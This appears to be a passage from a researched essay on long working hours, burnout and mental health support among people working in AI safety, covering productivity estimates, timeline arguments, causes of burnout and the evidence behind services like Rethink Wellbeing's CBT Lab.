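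The companies volunteered, and employees rated themselves, perhaps generously if they hoped to keep the extra day off. The trial did not analyse company-wide productivity, although more than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week. Because the companies also cut meetings, the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the day off. An earlier Icelandic trial, which cut the week from 40 hours to 35 or 36 for about 2,500 workers, has similar limits. Workers reported less stress afterwards, but *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of such trials, notes that the trial did not adjust for other influences. Both trials show that people in ordinary jobs feel better when they work less than a normal week. Neither tested what happens when someone devoted to their work goes from 60 hours to 45, which is the choice many people in AI safety face.

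### How much burnout would cancel the gain

Whether longer hours are justified depends heavily on the missing numbers. Suppose one researcher works 45 hours a week and never burns out, while another works 60 and sometimes does.

| Value of each hour past 50 | Useful hours in a 60-hour week | Working time burnout must remove before 45 hours wins |
|---|---|---|
| Same as any other hour | 60 | More than 25% (1 − 45/60) |
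| Half | 55 | More than about 18% (1 − 45/55) |
| None | 50 | More than 10% (1 − 45/50) |

Over four years, 25% is a full year off work, 18% is nearly nine months and 10% is about five months. Two bad weeks every winter would fall well short of all three. Recommending shorter hours only to increase output therefore makes sense only if burnout is common or long-lasting, or if the later hours produce almost nothing. Alterman's years of depression would easily have passed the threshold.

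The example leaves out the suffering involved and the serious mistakes that tired people may make in addition to getting less done. Nobody has measured how much more burnout, if any, a 60-hour week causes in AI safety. Some people think burnout comes more from a lack of reward than from long hours. A commenter on *Advice to a new EA org employee* called 40 or 60 hours a real choice, because the longer week probably raises the risk of burnout but gets a lot more done "for as long as it lasts". The answer surely also varies from person to person. In *Hiking an analogy for sustainable work*, a manager wants people to work the hours at which they do their best work, whether that is 40 a week or a sustainable 60.

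### Marathon or sprint

Suppose the researcher working 60 hours a week burns out after exactly two years and leaves the field for good. If every hour counts equally, they will have done as much as their 45-hour colleague does in two years and eight months. If the work stops mattering within that time, the 60-hour researcher contributes more, but if it matters for ten years, the colleague contributes nearly four times as much. People often say that AI safety is "a marathon, not a sprint", and Elmore's "long war" and Greenberg's comparison with Olympic athletes make a similar point. As an argument about output, this is a claim about timelines, namely that the work will matter for much longer than a person can sprint.

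The LessWrong post made the claim by comparing two houses. Alarm helps people trapped in a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, alarm leaves them just as trapped and also exhausted. Its author, Val, proposed that people reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 still felt much as it had in 2025. One commenter called this "exactly the wrong policy", because it meant sprinting now and relaxing as the danger approached. The commenter wanted most people to relax now and sprint near the end, with a few always sprinting as a hedge, and told anyone who expected the end in under two years to ignore this advice.

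That exception now applies to more people. In mid-2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. A month later his co-founder Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg. Hassabis and Legg founded the same company and may not represent experts in general, but someone who trusts their forecasts can't reject a sprint on the grounds that AGI is decades away.

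Even so, the work might not end when AGI arrives. If the most dangerous period comes afterwards, someone who sprinted through 2027 could be burned out when they are most needed. Sprinting near the end also requires people to recognise when the end is near, and they have misjudged this before. Anna Salamon, who has worked on AI risk since the 2000s, told herself in 2009 that she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort. More than a decade later, she still thought she was a non-negligible part of it.

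Salamon's main argument would still hold if timelines were short. *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (Salamon, 2022) argues that sensible sacrifices depend on how long an emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it. Skipping sleep may help with a five-hour problem, but not with one that will take a year. Someone about to lose their home knows that paying the mortgage will save it, so long hours at a mind-numbing job may be worth it. When nobody has an accurate plan, general abilities such as curiosity, scientific knowledge, friendships and the habit of finishing things are more likely to help than whatever people would gain by wearing them down. Salamon thought that plans for making AI safe were poor, and said her conclusion depended more on this than on timelines. She saw people burning themselves out over "random ML internships" because AI was an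 emergency, and thought this was a bad trade.

A commenter, Buck, countered that some people are good enough to hire if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Their best option might be to try 60, accepting that they may burn out and leave the field for good, especially if work done now is worth much more than work done later. Salamon agreed in part. She had no objection to people trying a 60-hour week to see how it went, and she thought they would probably produce more than they would on 35 hours if all that mattered were one engineering project and they would be relevant to it for only a year or two. But she denied that AI safety was like that in general. She argued that no single project was most of what mattered, that managers were in short supply, and that much of the work was noticing when a plan had stopped making sense, which she expected people on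 35 hours to do better.

Her last point is a judgement from experience, without data to support it. The distinction between clear and unclear tasks is still useful, and more so as timelines shorten. A policy aide with a month to amend a bill knows what the extra hours are for, but a researcher who is unsure which problem to work on may spend them on the wrong one.

### Competition over hours, and what it does to judgement

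People also work long hours because others admire them for it. The contributor who recommended 60-hour weeks saw this as an advantage, arguing that hard work is a sign of commitment that is hard to fake, and that it could replace frugality in a movement that now had more money. Some technology start-ups openly advertise "996", a schedule of nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. Ronacher (2025), in *996*, objects to this, although he is a programmer who happily codes past midnight, because he also wants time for his wife and children, long walks and serious conversation.

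A signal of this kind rewards people for the hours they work, regardless of what they achieve. If colleagues compare hours, each has a reason to work slightly longer than the rest, but nobody's relative standing improves when they all do. In *You're enough*, a productivity coach tries to separate respect from hours worked. The coach admires people who do the most impactful work they can, whether that means 70 hours a week, 30 because they want to be home with a child, or 15 because of illness. The coach compares hours to donations, since one can admire a person who gives away half their income without expecting everyone to do the same.

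Long-hours cultures can also harm organisations. Even the LessWrong commenter who defended 70 hours would bet, though not at extreme odds, that an organisation hurts its productivity by emphasising very long hours (above 60 or so), unless it takes special care to hire people who suit them. Such an organisation will also lose good candidates who have children or poor health. The mistake may be hard to notice, because the people who stay are those who can cope with the hours.

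Overwork may also make it harder to tell whether the work is any good. An AI researcher who helps build the Olmo language models writes in *Burning out* that working too hard leads to narrower, less creative approaches and makes technical dead ends harder to spot. *A reflection I worked too much* describes side projects that took up 10 to 15 hours a week. The writer mostly enjoyed them and never felt burnt out, but later decided that many had little value and that being so busy had got in the way of thinking clearly about them. If that is common, a person can feel well on a 70-hour week and still be misusing the time, and a rule based on how people feel about their hours would miss this.

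Elias Schmied turned this concern into a general argument in *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026). Schmied argues that people in AI safety can't be sure their work does more good than harm, so they need to watch closely for signs that they are mistaken. Technical research may speed up the development of dangerous systems, a badly written law may leave things worse, and protests may turn the public against the cause. But the harder people push towards a goal, the more they distort the evidence in its favour and the less room they have to step back, so other things being equal, they should try less hard. Schmied does not say how much less, and allows that the reasons for trying harder may outweigh this one. He calls the distortion well known in psychology but cites no study of it, so it is unclear how much working shorter hours would improve a person's judgement.

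One reader, Toby, replied that what matters is whether the field as a whole judges well. In a court, the prosecution and the defence each argue for a conclusion fixed in advance, and the better case can still win. AI safety might work the same way, with committed people pushing rival plans and others choosing between them. This is the best objection to the argument because it accepts that effort distorts individual judgement but denies that everyone should therefore try less hard. Schmied answered that markets correct mistakes because bad businesses fail, whereas nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the long-term future. He also suspected that the most influential people are among those who try hardest, in which case the people choosing between plans would be as biased as those promoting them.

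## Causes other than long hours, and the help on offer

Several people who have burned out, or watched friends do so, think long hours are seldom the main cause. They have seen people take months off and come back to the same misery, and they don't expect a shorter week to fix much. Both sides of the argument about hours, by contrast, assume that long hours wear people out.

### Lost hope, neglected values and missing rewards

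One contributor to the EA Forum argues that burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from a lack of hope. Someone who expects their project to fail, and expects to die if it does, will be miserable whatever hours they work. The contributor knows many people who took weeks or months off and then had the same problem, because nothing about the project had changed.

The contributor advises people to first estimate how likely their project is to help. If the chance is too small, their hopelessness is justified and they should do something else. If the project is a long shot worth taking, they need other ways to keep going, since expected value calculations motivate few people. They might choose work they enjoy day to day, spend a minute or two each day imagining that the plan succeeds, and spend more time with hopeful people. Imagining success and seeking out optimists could lead people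 to overrate their plans, so the honest assessment has to come first.

Hopelessness can also be a symptom of depression, and the contributor suggests two ways to check. People who feel hopeless about most things, not only AI, are probably depressed. And if someone has thought the odds were poor for years but mostly felt fine, the odds probably aren't what is troubling them now. In Greenberg's 2026 survey, 59% of respondents ticked burnout but only 29% ticked hopelessness or depression. At least half of those who ticked burnout didn't tick hopelessness or depression, so "usually" seems too strong for that sample.

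Logan Strohl, who writes on LessWrong, thinks effective altruists burn out because they spend years serving the values they believe they should have while neglecting the ones they do have. If so, a holiday helps only while it lasts, and only if the person spends it on something they care about. Strohl suggests an exercise from a book about autistic people who hide their condition, in which the reader recalls five moments when they felt fully alive, describes each in detail and asks why it stayed with them. Strohl had always claimed to value independence, and once learned to butcher a deer after being upset at not knowing how, but independence did not seem central to any of Strohl's moments.

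A reader of Strohl's post commented that burnout often comes from a mismatch between responsibility and power. The more responsible people feel for an outcome, the more influence they need over it to keep their efforts from seeming pointless. This describes AI safety well, since a junior researcher can feel responsible for the survival of humanity and have no say in what any AI company does. Strohl agreed that something like this was probably a factor and added a note to the post saying its model was incomplete.

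In 2026 another EA Forum contributor, who had burned out badly a few years earlier, described burnout as putting more into a job than one gets back in meaning, autonomy, company or praise. Some people can work 70 hours a week because they get enough back, while others burn out on 35. Most people eventually leave a job that drains them. To explain why some in EA don't, the contributor blamed the belief that staying has enormous expected value, colleagues who tell people they are indispensable, and a habit of trusting clever arguments over one's own feelings. The contributor's own job got a little better and then worse again for about two years, until one day they came into the office, tried to start working and could not.

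On this account, a holiday gives people just enough energy to go back to whatever was draining them. The contributor advises people to ask themselves whether they could leave, even if they don't plan to, and to treat it as a danger sign if leaving feels almost impossible. The contributor also suggests that anyone who feels indispensable ask their manager or board to plan for their departure, and that they work out what the job fails to give them and ask for it. A commenter who runs a coaching charity suggested recording one's energy before and after each kind of task. An hour of administration was as tiring for them as six hours of anything else, so they hired someone to do it and can now work longer hours.

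After the collapse, the contributor could plan only about a week ahead and spent the days on chess, video games and YouTube. Having a partner, friends and savings probably helped, but these are hard to acquire once someone is ill.

These explanations rest on their authors' own experience and that of people they know. They are hard to test, because almost anyone who burns out can look back and find a hope they had lost or a reward they never got. They fit the research that Bianchi and Schonfeld cite, in which workload had only a small average effect on burnout. A holiday can serve as a rough test, since someone who still feels well a month after coming back was probably just tired, while someone who feels awful again within a few days has reason to look at the work itself.

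### Whether existential risk is a special burden

In August 2026 Julian Hazell, who works in AI safety, wrote on the EA Forum about the anxiety many people in the field feel, and cited Greenberg's survey as evidence that such problems are common. Readers disagreed about the cause.

Some thought that working on catastrophic risks harms people in ways that ordinary jobs do not. One compared the effect to the trauma that can come from constant contact with other people's suffering. A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety takes a similar view in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* and reports patterns of problems "highly specific to this group". However, a therapist sees only people who seek therapy, and may not see many overworked people from other fields to compare them with. *Knowing too much alone* likens people in AI safety to climate scientists, whose distress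 grew as the evidence accumulated and who had few people around them able to help. Its author knows of no study of this in AI safety and admits to reasoning by analogy.

Another reader suspected that this explanation was partly flattering, because it is nicer to blame one's suffering on the importance of one's work than on long hours, competition for status and an uncertain career. The reader compared Greenberg's results with figures on early-career academics that an AI model had found. These came from two surveys by the journal Nature (of 6,320 PhD students and 7,600 postdoctoral researchers), studies of 302 Australian PhD students and 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin, and a meta-analysis of nine studies with 15,626 PhD students.

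| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving work behind | 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns (Nature, PhD students) |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts (Australian study) |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry about the work | 17% had clinically significant symptoms (meta-analysis) |
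| Depression | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% had clinically significant symptoms (meta-analysis) |
| Loneliness | 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% were severely or very severely lonely (Berlin study, during the pandemic) |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns (Nature, postdocs) |

The comparison is loose because almost every row compares answers to two different questions. People can rank work–life balance as a concern and still be able to switch off, and ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is much easier than scoring above a clinical threshold. Greenberg's respondents also included animal welfare campaigners and people well past the start of their careers. The questionnaires for clinical disorders are the most comparable. Very few of Greenberg's respondents appeared to have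 major depression, whereas about a quarter of the PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of it. The cut-offs may differ, but these results hardly suggest that AI safety work is more damaging than a PhD.

A defender of the special burden had a good reply. Academia is notorious for poor pay, too many PhDs and too few secure jobs, but AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as anxious without those pressures, something else must be affecting them.

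A third reader answered that much of the field does have those pressures. A 2025 count found about 1,100 full-time workers at organisations that identify themselves with AI safety, which is probably a considerable underestimate. People who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026. The two numbers can't be compared directly, because many fellowships last nine to twelve weeks. If the average were three months, the places would be equivalent to 500 to 625 people working full-time for a year, still a large share of the field.

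The same reader gave figures on fellowships. MATS, a well-known fellowship for AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently 4% to 7%. MATS followed up one group of 18 fellows who had stayed on for an extension. Five months later, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. Among 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another such fellowship. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni are still in AI safety. The reader took this to mean that people move from one temporary post to the next, but it could also mean that many of them found lasting jobs.

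This counters the claim that AI safety lacks academia's pressures, but it does not show that those pressures cause the distress. Testing this would require comparing people in secure jobs with people on short fellowships. If both groups were equally anxious, job insecurity would look like a poor explanation. Greenberg gave no such breakdown. 80,000 Hours has collected data on AI safety careers since 2024 but does not appear to have published figures on who has a stable job.

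### Management, job fit and friends outside the field

Another post from August 2026 argues that the AI safety field puts great effort into recruiting people but gives little attention to what happens to them afterwards. Its author spent that summer on a residency at Constellation, a workspace in the San Francisco Bay Area that many AI safety organisations share. Programmes count applications, placements and new organisations. Someone can succeed by all of those measures and still burn out within six months because of a bad manager, an unsuitable role or a city they hate.

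Several residents were surprised by how poorly some senior people managed them. These managers left expectations unclear and dropped tasks that weren't urgent. The author suspects that a field built around very high stakes rewards excellence in an emergency more than reliable follow-through. A junior researcher who spends a week unsure what their manager wants loses that week of work and probably some motivation.

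Job fit is a particular problem for people who join in mid-career. They may have to give up a secure job and move their family, and a retreat or a grant does little for them unless some role needs the skills they spent ten years learning. They have also worked in good law firms or security teams, so they are more likely to notice weak management.

Newcomers can also lose touch with people outside the field. One resident burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional career, seemingly not because of workload alone. This person already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and the Bay Area scene made it harder. The author values old friends partly because they knew the person before AI safety and may notice changes that newer friends miss. Family and friends can accept that the risk is real and still think dropping out of university over it is a mistake.

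All this comes from one summer in an unusually intense place, and the author isn't sure how common the problems are. To find out, the author planned to interview people in AI safety in autumn 2026, along with their relatives, partners and former colleagues where possible. The author promised to take the concern less seriously if the first ten interviews suggested that these relationships were mostly fine.

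### Directories, advice and coaching

Some of the help that people in AI safety still recommend to each other no longer exists. AI Safety Support, a charity that gave newcomers advice and offered free health coaching, closed in July 2023, according to *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. In the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, the charity's founder attributed the closure to burnout and lack of money. The charity ran out of money while waiting for a grant decision from a fund that, the founder later learned, was itself short of money. A private donor who could have paid for a year had held back, assuming that the fund's silence meant it had doubts.

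*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2022), a widely shared collection of resources for people distressed about AI, was last updated in April 2023. AISafety.com is more current, but it mainly helps people find careers. *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* introduced the site's directory of advisors who offer calls to people who want to work in the field. The site also lists Upgradable, a non-profit that helps people working on existential risk organise their lives and work.

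Volunteers at the EA Mental Health Navigator used to meet people one to one and help them find care, but Mental Health Navigator (2025) reports that this service closed permanently in early 2024. Volunteers had moved on to new jobs, and recruiting and training each replacement cost £400 to £500. Two websites remain, a general one and one for effective altruists, where Julia Wise maintains lists of therapists and coaches. The Mental Health Navigator warned in an earlier description that only a handful of the providers accepted insurance and that most were in the United States or Britain. Hazell did not find such lists very helpful when looking for a therapist.

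### The CBT groups

Rethink Wellbeing's CBT Lab is the most active of these services and the one with the most data. Groups of about five or six people meet online for 90 minutes a week with a trained volunteer and practise CBT techniques between sessions. The programme lasts twelve weeks and takes four to five hours a week. It is free apart from a deposit of up to $200, which Rethink Wellbeing returns to people who attend at least eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys. Applications for the winter 2026–27 groups closed on 5 October. The charity's operations lead said in August that it wanted to make AI safety one of its main priorities for that round.

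*Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) analysed 218 participants from 2023 to 2025, all recruited from the EA community. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on symptoms, wellbeing and productivity before the programme and again in week 12. All three measures improved by small to moderate amounts in each of the three years. Average depression scores fell by about 2 to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 24. Anxiety also fell, but the drop was statistically significant only in 2025.

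There was no control group. People tend to join such a programme when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better three months later whatever they did. In 2023 Rethink Wellbeing announced plans for a randomised trial the following year. But *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, the trial it registered, let participants choose between versions of the programme and had no group that went without. The analysis found no reliable difference between the standard groups, groups that used another kind of therapy, and a cheaper version with much less guidance. The cheaper version may work just as well, but the result would be the same if most of the improvement had little to do with the programme. With only 37 to 57 people in each version, the trial could also have missed a real difference.

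In a comment on Hazell's post, the operations lead wrote that the programme could add four to eight productive hours a week. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* explains how the charity arrived at eight for 2024. Participants reported working 2.7 more hours a week and rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which the charity converted into another 5.2 hours. So about a third of the gain is more time at work, and the rest depends on how productive people felt. The calculation leaves out 11 of the 59 people who started, because they dropped out or skipped the last survey. If they gained nothing, the average falls to about 6.4 hours. Participants also knew that the charity advertised higher productivity, which may have made their ratings more generous.

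The true effect could be much smaller and still make the programme worthwhile. The programme takes 48 to 60 hours, so a gain of two hours a week would make up for that time in about six months if it lasted. Nobody has shown that it lasts that long, since the published results stop at week 12. Twelve weeks of CBT may suit someone whose perfectionism or guilt makes work harder, but it will not fix a bad manager or a grant that is about to run out.

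### Why few people ask for help

Rethink Wellbeing reported that in 2023, 74% of the effective altruists it surveyed said their needs for mental health support were unmet or only partly met. Yet a coach who replied to Hazell said that, outside conferences, only about a dozen enquiries had come from the EA community in nearly five years, and fewer than half of those people became clients. The coach counted 80 providers in the Navigator's lists and 122 members in an online channel for coaches and therapists, and could not explain why so few people got in touch.

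Some people may not use the services because they don't know about them. Rethink Wellbeing advertises mainly on forums, on Slack and through organisations it already knows, and its operations lead said that reaching anyone else was its main difficulty. Cost matters too, since an hour of coaching or therapy typically costs $100 to $200. Some researchers may also be bound by confidentiality agreements or reluctant to discuss dangerous ideas, though a LessWrong reader asked whether any company really stops its staff from talking to a therapist about their work.

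One coach's enquiries are weak evidence about the market, and this coach admitted doing little to attract clients. An open slot with a coach also doesn't meet the needs of someone with severe depression. But if existing specialists have spare capacity, telling people about them and paying for the sessions will help more than training new ones.

### Hazell's proposals and the cost of doing nothing

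Hazell was unsure what would work and offered ideas for others to develop. These included a well-maintained network of therapists who understand AI safety, a version of the CBT groups for the field, generous mental health benefits from employers, peer support circles and better training for managers. Hazell also wanted the community to admire people less for being "hardcore". *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* makes a similar case for structured support and guesses that about $300,000 would cover everything on its list.

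Training managers seems the most promising of these if ordinary working conditions are to blame, and it would do some good even if they are not. Therapists who know the field would matter more if existential risk is a separate burden. But keeping all the help inside the community is risky. A LessWrong reader, citing an Asterisk magazine article, warned against having the same people as both research group and mental health support. A commenter on Hazell's post from another safety-critical industry described a cheaper option, in which staff from different companies met regularly to work through shared technical problems. Nobody intended the meetings as emotional support, but the commenter felt less alone with the problem afterwards.

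Hazell used Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, to estimate how much work the field loses to mental health problems. The estimate was 6% to 7% of total output, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between about 3% and 13%. It rests on assumptions because nobody has measured the loss. Hazell had only skimmed the model's reasoning but found the estimate plausible, and guessed that the real loss was larger. If the 52% of Greenberg's respondents who reported at least moderate harm to their effectiveness were typical, and accounted for the whole loss, each would be losing about an eighth of their output, or five hours of a 40-hour week, which is believable, though half or twice as much would be too.

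Hazell also guessed, after what the post calls "fake math", that the field should pay at least millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, to reduce the loss by one percentage point. Among 1,100 workers, one point is the work of 11 people. Two million dollars a year would be about $180,000 per person, which a funder might well accept, but $20 million would be $1.8 million per person, which would make sense only if the workforce were several times larger or its work extraordinarily valuable. A reader argued that the belief that the stakes are enormous makes people anxious but also brings them into the field and makes them work hard, so it may not be possible to recover all of the lost output without losing some motivation.
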